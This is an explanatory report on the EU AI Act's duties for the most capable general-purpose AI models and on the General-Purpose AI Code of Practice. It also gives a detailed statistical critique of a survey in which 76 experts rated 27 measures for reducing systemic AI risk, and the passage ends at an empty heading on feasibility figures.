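# Expert ratings of mitigations for systemic risks from general-purpose AI

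## What EU law asks of the most capable models, and how the Code was written

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates these models. It puts heavier duties on the companies behind the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Act states those duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025, explains them in detail. In the same two years, researchers asked specialists which safety measures would do most to reduce large-scale AI risks. In the main study, Risto Uuk and co-authors had 76 experts rate 27 measures.

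### Which models the heavier duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however it reaches the market, and that other companies can integrate into their own systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release. As a working test, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a measure of computation explained below) and it can generate language. The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

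Only some of these models count as models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. A model that gave usable help with weapons design through every product that contained it would probably meet this definition, but a fault in one bank's customer-service software would not.

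*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. The examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety. The recital also lists deliberate misuse, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, as well as offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves. The Commission's December 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, also mention discrimination and disinformation at scale. The list is open-ended, and the Code's drafters changed their selection from it more than once.

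Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk directly, so the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation in its training as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The FLOP count is the total number of calculations in that process, however fast they are done. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days.

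For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. The model uses about two of these to make its prediction, and the other four or so go to working out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

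A provider whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold must notify the European Commission, but it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Training compute is a rather blunt predictor, because better data or methods can make one model much more capable than another trained with the same compute. The Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission has described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

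### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
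- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- They must track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty is by far the broadest, but the Act barely specifies how to meet it. Apart from testing and cybersecurity, Article 55 prescribes no particular safeguard. A provider who read only this text could not tell whether it had to get an outside audit before release, set a level of risk at which it must stop development, or check who its customers are. The 76 experts rated measures like these.

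Article 56 of the EU AI Act leaves much of the substance of these duties to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate these codes. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the measures for assessing and managing them. Those measures must be proportionate to the risk and take account of its severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, and civil society, industry, academia and independent experts may support the process.

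They also set a tight deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties began to apply. If the code was not finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose its own common rules.

### From consultation to final text

The AI Office held a public consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024. At the end of September it convened a plenary of providers, researchers, civil-society groups and other interested parties, and divided the work among four groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on companies' internal governance. The chairs and their vice-chairs are the 13 independent experts whom Reuters credited with drawing up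 the Code (*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

The chairs wrote the Code and revised each draft after participants commented on it in writing and in meetings. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, which is also the date on the 76-expert survey. It already covered transparency, copyright and the management of systemic risk, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025.

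The drafters then missed the May deadline. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The drafters had condensed the part on systemic risk from sixteen commitments for the most capable models in the third draft to ten in the final text.

### What the final Code contains

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Its ten commitments are as follows.

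| No. | Commitment | What a signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a document on how it manages systemic risk |
| 2 | Systemic risk identification | Work out which systemic risks its model could pose |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Study each risk, partly by evaluating the model |
| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed |
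| 5 | Safety mitigations | Put safeguards in place throughout the model's life |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign responsibility for risk within the company, with resources to match |
| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities |
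| 10 | Additional documentation and transparency | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

Some of these commitments elaborate duties that Article 55 already states, most clearly those on security and incident reporting. Others have no direct counterpart in its wording, such as the commitments to set in advance how much risk a company will accept and to name the people responsible for it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers still have considerable discretion under the Code over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. One result is that evaluations from different companies are hard to compare.

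### What signing brings, and who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of demonstrating compliance would offer (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

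Signing the Code does not settle whether a company complies with the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require the regulator to treat a company that follows the text as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Under Article 55, European harmonised standards carry that presumption. A signatory to the Code therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree.

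Providers that do not sign the Code are still bound by the EU AI Act. Under *Article 55*, they must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. As GovAI points out, the Code also informs that assessment, so the Commission may still compare a non-signatory's practices with the Code.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first signatories, about 26 companies according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has since changed, and the version on the Commission's page has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

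Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet 2025, Euronews).

### Duties since 2025, enforcement since 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. The AI Office also accepted that signatories might need time to carry out everything they had promised, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example.

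That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The Digital Omnibus, adopted that July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 51 and 55 unchanged.

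The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, described the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Risto Uuk, who led the 76-expert survey, noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and the changes they had made in response. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build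 the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity was small at the outset, with 36 evaluators.

Article 56 provides for the Code to be reviewed and adapted, particularly as technical standards emerge. As far as public reporting shows, the Commission had announced no revision by early December 2026. Work has focused on interpreting the existing text. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that aims to ensure the Code is applied consistently, and in October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of Commitment 8 with a checklist for providers.

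## How 76 experts were asked about 27 measures

The survey of 76 experts ran in August 2024, shortly before drafting of the Code began. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) selected the measures, wrote a short description of each and chose whom to ask for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. The data are opinions, not observations of how the measures affected actual risks.

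### From a long list to 27 measures

The authors began by collecting 110 entries from academic papers, company reports and policy documents. This was a narrative review, so they chose sources by judgement rather than through a fixed search that others could repeat. The first 50 entries take the form of the statements in an earlier survey from the research centre GovAI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) reports that survey's 51 responses on what "AGI labs should" do. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements, but the statements concerned good practice in general, and respondents did not say which risk a practice would reduce.

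Uuk and colleagues used eight guiding criteria to choose among the measures they had found. They looked for measures that address a main cause of systemic risk or a weak point in risk management, and that could plausibly reduce the risk. They also favoured measures that experts had already recommended, that had succeeded in related fields, or that agreed with standard risk management. Each measure was meant to be neither too general nor too specific, and already in use at some companies but not all. The respondents therefore rated only measures that the researchers already considered plausible, which makes high ratings across the whole list less surprising.

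This first selection contained 37 measures. Fifteen people rated them ahead of a workshop on 14 June 2024, at a California conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. From the top down, their five highest-rated measures were:

1. risk thresholds that halt development when a model crosses them
2. a larger share of staff working on safety instead of capabilities
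3. risk assessments before deployment
4. outside audits
5. whistleblower protections

The five lowest were identifiers of AI-generated content (such as watermarks), restrictions on deepfakes, dual control (a rule that at least two people make each critical decision), access restrictions for users with a record of misuse, and ethics reviews. The raters' comments on these were mostly about evasion, such as that bad actors could use open-source models that add no watermark and banned users could open new accounts. On ethics reviews, one rater wrote that "recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be".

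No measure was rated "extremely effective" by eight or more of the 15 people. The paper concluded that providers need a portfolio of measures, and the main survey asked for a preferred combination as well as individual ratings.

They then reduced the 37 measures to 27, partly by merging. They combined chief risk officers, board risk committees, internal audits, ethics reviews and dual control into one measure called risk-focused governance structures. They also merged the sharing of security information into incident reporting, and staged release before a company makes a model's weights public into staged deployment. Six measures no longer appeared under their old names: limits on sudden jumps in capability, publication of risk assessments, outside checks of training data, restrictions on users with a record of misuse, deepfake restrictions, and identifiers of AI-generated content. The list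 also had two new names, external assessment of testing procedure and sharing safety cases.

These changes affect how to read the results. An expert who agreed that risk-focused governance structures would work may have been thinking of a board committee, or of the ethics reviews and dual control that the pilot's raters had put near the bottom. The deletions also meant that the main survey's specialists on democratic processes could not rate watermarks or deepfake restrictions, which bear directly on elections.

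The final list is below, in shortened wording. The grouping is for convenience and was not part of the survey.

| Measure | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| **Assessment and outside access** | |
| Pre-development risk assessments | Assess risks from forecast capabilities before training a model |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | Assess foreseeable misuse and test for dangerous capabilities before release |
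| Third-party pre-deployment model audits | Have an independent body assess the model's safety before release (an outside audit) |
| External assessment of testing procedure | Have outside evaluators check how well the company tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Vetted researcher access | Let public-interest researchers test the model, with legal protection |
| Advanced model access for vetted external researchers | Also let researchers fine-tune the model or inspect its internals, for example |
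| **Training** | |
| Data curation | Filter high-risk content out of the training data |
| Harmlessness training | Train the model, for example with human feedback, to avoid unsafe behaviour |
| Adversarial robustness | Train the model to resist jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat its safeguards |
| Unlearning techniques | Remove specific harmful capabilities, such as pathogen design |
| **Release and use** | |
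| Deploying powerful models in stages | Start with few users and widen access as confidence grows |
| Fine-tuning restrictions | Limit or monitor further training of the model by customers |
| Capability restrictions | Limit risky functions, such as acting autonomously or browsing the web |
| Know-your-customer checks | Verify users before giving access to models with high misuse potential |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | Ban such uses and enforce the ban |
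| Input and output filtering | Monitor for dangerous requests and answers |
| Bug bounty programmes | Reward people who report vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities |
| **Running the company** | |
| Safety drills | Practise the emergency response plan |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Halt development and deployment when a model crosses a line set by a third party |
| Risk-focused governance structures | Set up risk committees, a chief risk officer, internal audit and similar checks |
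| Whistleblower protections | Protect staff who report concerns |
| Safety vs. capabilities investments | Devote a significant share of staff and computing power to safety |
| Advanced information security | Protect model weights against theft by outsiders or staff |
| **Informing authorities** | |
| Safety incident reports and security information sharing | Report harms, near misses and cyber threats to governments and others concerned |
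| Sharing safety cases | Show a regulator the argument that a model is safe |
| Transparent governance structures | Tell a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | Register large training runs with a state body in advance |

### What the respondents saw

Respondents first read an overview of systemic risks as the EU AI Act defines them. The questions concerned models above the Act's compute threshold, which at the time probably included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. For every measure, respondents stated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks:

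- disruptions of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes, such as civil discourse and elections
- CBRN risks and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Uuk and colleagues took these categories from the Act. They did not include a category for loss of human control over a model, although Recital 110 also mentions this risk and it is a central concern of AI safety research. The experts therefore did not directly rate how well each measure would keep a model under control.

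The grid below reconstructs the question for one measure from the published description and answer options. The layout on screen may have differed.

**Third-party pre-deployment model audits.** Before deployment, outside auditors, such as governments or independent bodies, assess the model and either judge its safety or contribute to that judgement. They receive access to a fine-tuning interface or other suitable technical means.

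| This measure would effectively reduce: | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neutral | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | I don't know | Not feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of critical sectors | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| CBRN risks | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

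Respondents rated the measures on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". "Not feasible" meant the respondent thought the measure was not yet technically possible, regardless of its cost or political prospects. Respondents could also explain their ratings in writing and suggest measures missing from the list.

The agreement rate is the share of all 76 experts who chose "strongly agree" or "somewhat agree". Experts who chose "I don't know" count towards the total, which lowers the rate. If 20 of the 76 did not know whether a measure would help, its agreement rate could not exceed 74%, even if everyone else agreed. A low rate can reflect unfamiliarity as well as doubt, especially for a specialised technique such as unlearning.

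Respondents also chose the ten measures they would combine, which made them set priorities. In the ratings, they could agree with all 27. If everyone had picked ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the selections (10 ÷ 27), so a measure chosen by 40% of respondents has only about average support.

The wording of one measure, "sharing safety cases", is uncertain because the published table gives it the same description as "transparent governance structures". Both are described as disclosing to a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. That description does not fit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

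Respondents probably saw a different description from the published one. Their comments on safety cases mention an exception for proprietary information, which the published version lacks. The pilot's description of publishing risk assessments did have such an exception, so the authors may have reused part of it. The ratings differ too. Twenty experts strongly agreed that transparent governance structures would reduce negative effects on democratic processes, but only nine strongly agreed that sharing safety cases would. The different names alone could explain some of that gap. A copying error in the published table is most likely, so the exact wording that respondents rated is unknown.

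### Who answered

Uuk and colleagues targeted 303 people, of whom 76 (one in four) completed the survey and another 29 began but did not finish. The length may have put some of them off, since rating 27 measures for each of four risks meant giving 108 ratings. If people who expected little from such measures were more likely to ignore the invitation or give up, the published agreement rates are too high. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge possible response bias, but its size and direction can't be determined from the survey.

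About 29 of the 76 experts specialized in AI safety and 8 in critical infrastructure. The other fields were democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination and bias. Of the respondents, 31 worked in academia, 30 at non-profits and only 6 in industry. The paper lists the small number from industry as a limitation. This matters because companies would have to carry out the measures, and their staff are likely to know more about where a filter or an internal reporting line fails.

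The researchers used purposive sampling, which means they chose people for their knowledge instead of at random. They looked for influential publications, leadership roles in professional organisations and participation in major AI conferences, and aimed for a mix of regions and institutions. This is a sensible way to study a subject that few people know well, but it does not allow a statistical estimate of what all experts think. With a random sample of 76, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction. No margin can be calculated for this survey because nobody knows how likely any given expert was to be chosen. Small differences between measures deserve little weight in any case, because a gap of five percentage points represents only four people.

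Every expert rated the measures against all four risks, including those outside their own field. A specialist in discrimination could judge whether customer checks would reduce the risk of biological weapons, and that answer counted as much as a CBRN specialist's. Even if all eight experts on critical infrastructure had rejected a measure for critical sectors, its agreement rate for that risk could still have reached 89%. The overall rates therefore reflect the views of a mixed group, of which AI safety specialists were the largest part.

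### What respondents had to assume

Respondents were told to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. This gave everyone the same scenario and separated a measure's value from the chance that a company would neglect it or do it badly. The pilot had shown how easily people mix the two. One rater thought outside audits would be powerful only if someone had defined acceptable risk and would keep a failing model off the market. Others at the workshop doubted that measures would work if companies with a conflict of interest managed them alone.

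The assumption of good oversight probably helps some measures more than others. Whistleblower protections and risk thresholds depend heavily on the law and on a regulator willing to act, so the assumption removes one of their main weaknesses. The main obstacle to unlearning is technical, and good oversight would do less to overcome it.

Real conditions are also less favourable, because the Code is voluntary and the AI Office has few evaluators. An outside audit that would work under a well-equipped regulator may achieve much less if nobody has time to read the report.

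The question did not cover cost either. Moving a significant share of a company's staff and computing power to safety would usually cost far more than a bug bounty programme, but respondents rated both only for their effect on risk. Side effects could also make a measure less desirable even if it works. Giving outside researchers access to a model's internals can help them find faults, but it also means more people could leak or misuse the model. Customer checks may stop some criminals but reduce everyone's privacy.

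Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who agreed a measure would reduce a risk did not necessarily endorse it. An expert could think that registering large training runs would reduce a risk and still oppose a law requiring it. Yet their policy advice goes further than the ratings, as they write that effective regulation should mandate robust reporting, independent oversight and several layers of mitigation. A legislator would also need to know what these duties cost and how they work in ordinary companies. Uuk and colleagues leave resource constraints, regulatory capacity and differences in organisational culture to future research.

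## Which measures the experts rated highest and lowest

Of the 27 measures, incident reports drew the widest agreement. 69 of the 76 experts agreed that they would effectively reduce risks to critical sectors, and the same number agreed for CBRN risks. When the experts had to pick ten measures to combine, however, they picked outside audits most often. Unlearning, which tries to remove harmful capabilities from a model, had the lowest average agreement rate and was picked least often.

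### The eight recommended measures

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures. The table lists them by average agreement rate across the four risks, with rates calculated from the paper's charts.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | Range | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 70–91% | 55% |
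| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 70–86% | 53% |
| Outside audits | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 62–87% | 64% |
| External assessment of testing procedure | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 63–83% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 66–75% | 54% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 59–79% | 49% |
| Input and output filtering | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 51–84% | 42% |
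| Intolerable risk thresholds | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% | 51–78% | 45% |

Ten measures meet the two conditions that the paper states, so those conditions alone do not produce the list of eight. More than 40% of the experts put each of the ten in their top ten, and more than half agreed that each would work against each of the four risks. The ten are the eight listed measures plus staged deployment and devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety. Agreement on devoting these resources to safety was at least 62% for every risk, while agreement on governance structures, filtering and risk thresholds, which are on the list, fell below 62% for at least one risk.

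Some of the eight also passed narrowly. For democratic processes, 39 of the 76 experts agreed that risk thresholds would help, and the same number agreed that filtering would. With one fewer supporter, either measure would have had exactly 50% and would not have passed.

The paper's abstract highlights three measures: incident reports, outside audits, and pre-deployment risk assessments. It cites agreement above 60% for every risk and inclusion in the top ten by more than 40% of experts. Whistleblower protections, external assessment of testing, and safety spending also meet both thresholds, and 41 experts put whistleblower protections in their top ten, compared with 40 for pre-deployment risk assessments. Highlighting the three is defensible because they have the highest average agreement rates, but the next few measures are close behind.

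In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues had already reported overwhelming support among their 51 experts for two of the three measures, pre-deployment risk assessments and outside audits. The two surveys are not fully independent, since they share many measures and an author, Noemi Dreksler.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that experts consider a few measures the most effective, but that the efficacy of risk management is "still being assessed". It advises policymakers to seek more evidence from real-world use.

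### The other 19 measures

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model access for vetted external researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |
| Vetted researcher access | 71% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 36% |
| Safety vs. capabilities investments | 71% | 62% | 79% | 70% | 41% |
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
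| Sharing safety cases | 67% | 50% | 67% | 62% | 30% |
| Pre-development risk assessments | 61% | 55% | 66% | 53% | 34% |
| Adversarial robustness | 64% | 45% | 68% | 54% | 33% |
| Deploying powerful models in stages | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 41% |
| Capability restrictions | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Data curation | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
| Know-your-customer checks | 62% | 53% | 70% | 39% | 29% |
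| Bug bounty programmes | 57% | 41% | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning restrictions | 46% | 51% | 61% | 53% | 24% |
| Safety drills | 64% | 43% | 63% | 34% | 16% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61% | 46% | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Harmlessness training | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% | 18% |
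| Unlearning techniques | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Of the measures that were not recommended, advanced access for outside researchers, which can include inspecting and changing a model's internals, came closest to being recommended. It had the fourth-highest average agreement rate and ranked first for bias. In the top-ten exercise, 30 experts chose it, one fewer than it needed to reach the 40% threshold.

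The three measures at the bottom of the table have little in common. Unlearning was a young technique, pre-registration only involves telling a state body that a large training run is coming, and harmlessness training was already a standard part of how companies built chatbots. Only five of the 76 experts strongly agreed that harmlessness training would reduce disruptions of critical sectors, although another 23 somewhat agreed.

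### Why the two rankings differ

Experts rated each measure against one risk at a time, but they chose their top ten by considering all the systemic risks together. Because they had only ten choices, they could leave out a useful measure in favor of another that did much the same job.

This may explain why researcher access ranked lower in the top-ten exercise than in average agreement. Advanced access fell from fourth to fourteenth, and ordinary vetted access fell from sixth to fifteenth. An expert who had already chosen outside audits and external assessment of testing might have felt that outsiders had enough access. Uuk and colleagues similarly suggest that these measures may seem to contribute less when combined with others.

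Prohibiting high-stakes applications rose the most, from 24th place in average agreement to sixth in the top-ten exercise. Uuk and colleagues think experts may find a ban more effective alongside other measures. Respondents rated a description stating that a ban requires know-your-customer checks, so some may have chosen the ban to cover both. Only 29% chose the checks as a separate measure.

Agreement rates don't show how strongly experts agreed, because they count "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree". Whistleblower protections ranked seventh by average agreement but second, behind incident reports, by the share of experts who strongly agreed. They ranked third in the top-ten exercise. Risk thresholds had the third-highest share of strong agreement and rose from joint eleventh by average agreement to joint seventh in the top-ten exercise. Experts probably filled their top ten with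 the measures they felt most sure about.

The experts' fields explain part of audits' lead over other measures. Of the 29 AI safety specialists, 22 put audits in their top ten. Among the other 47 experts, 27 chose audits and 26 chose whistleblower protections. Strong agreement does not explain the lead, since several other measures had about as much of it.

Some other measures depended even more on the mix of respondents:

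| Measure in top ten | AI safety specialists (29) | All other experts (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 22 (76%) | 27 (57%) |
| Incident reports | 20 (69%) | 22 (47%) |
| Deploying powerful models in stages | 17 (59%) | 14 (30%) |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 15 (52%) | 25 (53%) |
| Whistleblower protections | 15 (52%) | 26 (55%) |
| Vetted researcher access | 6 (21%) | 21 (45%) |
| Pre-development risk assessments | 2 (7%) | 24 (51%) |

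AI safety specialists and experts from other fields differed most on risk assessments before a model is trained. Half of the experts from other fields wanted them in the combination, but almost none of the AI safety specialists did. A survey with fewer AI safety specialists would probably have ranked these assessments much higher and staged deployment lower. Whistleblower protections and pre-deployment risk assessments had nearly equal support in both groups, so their rankings depend less on who answered.

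Uuk and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between the two rankings. The survey was long and complex, so the differences might reflect inconsistent answers instead of real preferences. Experts who had just given 108 ratings may not have checked that their ten choices matched those ratings.

### Agreement fell as the risks became more diffuse

Averaged over all 27 measures, the agreement rate was 70% for CBRN risks, 65% for disruptions of critical sectors, 57% for bias and discrimination, and 52% for harm to democratic processes. All eight recommended measures scored lower for democratic processes than for CBRN risks. The gap was 33 percentage points for filtering and nine for whistleblower protections.

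The most likely reason is that a safeguard works best when someone can recognise the harm it is meant to stop. The survey's examples of dangerous outputs to filter were malware-like code and viral genome sequences, which a filter has a reasonable chance of catching. But harm to an election may come from thousands of messages that each look like ordinary political opinion, and much of the damage depends on who spreads them and where.

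Safety drills fit this explanation. Nearly two thirds of the experts thought drills would help against CBRN risks and disruptions of critical sectors, but only 43% thought they would help against risks to democratic processes and 34% against bias. In their comments, experts called drills effective for acute risks but less applicable to harms that develop slowly, partly because realistic exercises for such harms are hard to design.

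The experts ranked the measures differently for bias and gave them lower ratings on average. Incident reports ranked clearly first for critical sectors but only joint sixth for bias, behind advanced researcher access, outside audits, pre-deployment risk assessments, ordinary researcher access and external assessment of testing. Discrimination often shows up only when someone compares a model's answers across many people or groups, so access for testers may reveal more than reports of single events. Of the 76 experts, 36 strongly agreed that data curation would reduce bias, more than for any other measure. Capability restrictions scored 75% for CBRN risks but 33% for bias, presumably because stopping a model from browsing the web or acting on its own does little to reduce prejudice in its answers.

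The survey named broad categories of risk and left respondents to imagine the details, which weakens these comparisons. Some participants told the researchers that specific scenarios would have helped, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen or a criminal group fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. Experts who disagreed about a measure may have had different threats in mind. The list of measures also left out watermarks and deepfake restrictions, which may have lowered the average for democratic processes.

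### Which differences are larger than chance

The usual formula for a margin of error shows how precise a single agreement rate could be at best. For a rate of 70% among 76 people, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.10

If the 76 experts had been a random sample, an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the rate among all experts of this kind would probably lie between 60% and 80%. Even with this margin, which understates the uncertainty for a hand-picked sample, the average agreement rates of 81%, 79% and 77% for the three leading measures are too close to rank them.

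Comparisons between two measures can be somewhat more precise, because the same people rated both. For critical sectors, 69 of the 76 experts agreed that incident reports would help and 60 agreed that outside audits would, a gap of about 12 percentage points. If the answers had come from two separate random groups of 76, the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points. With a single group, optimists who agree with both measures and sceptics who agree with neither don't affect the gap, because they change both rates equally.

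Suppose that 12 experts agreed only about incident reports and three only about audits. The gap is still nine people, but its margin of error shrinks to just under ten points. The margin would be wider if more experts had agreed about only one of the two measures and the gap had stayed the same. Calculating the actual margin requires the individual answers, but the published charts show only the totals for each measure.

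Pairing each expert's answers helps less with the top-ten exercise, where measures competed for places. In that exercise, 49 experts chose audits and 42 chose incident reports. If 20 experts chose only audits and 13 chose only incident reports, the gap of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points. The survey therefore gives good reason to place both measures near the top, but little to rank audits first.

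The 40% line in the top-ten exercise is also a weak cutoff. To pass, a measure needed picks from 31 of the 76 experts, only three more than the average of about 28 (37%). If all the experts had picked their ten at random, about eight of the 27 measures would have passed, compared with the 13 that did.

If the experts had picked measures at random, a measure would seldom have received more than 36 votes or fewer than 20. Five measures received more than 36: outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections, pre-deployment risk assessments and risk-focused governance structures. Another five received fewer than 20: fine-tuning restrictions, pre-registration, harmlessness training, safety drills and unlearning. Chance could easily produce the vote counts of the remaining 17, which include three of the eight recommended measures (external assessment of testing, risk thresholds and filtering).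 The case for those three rests mainly on their agreement rates.

### What the feasibility figures mean

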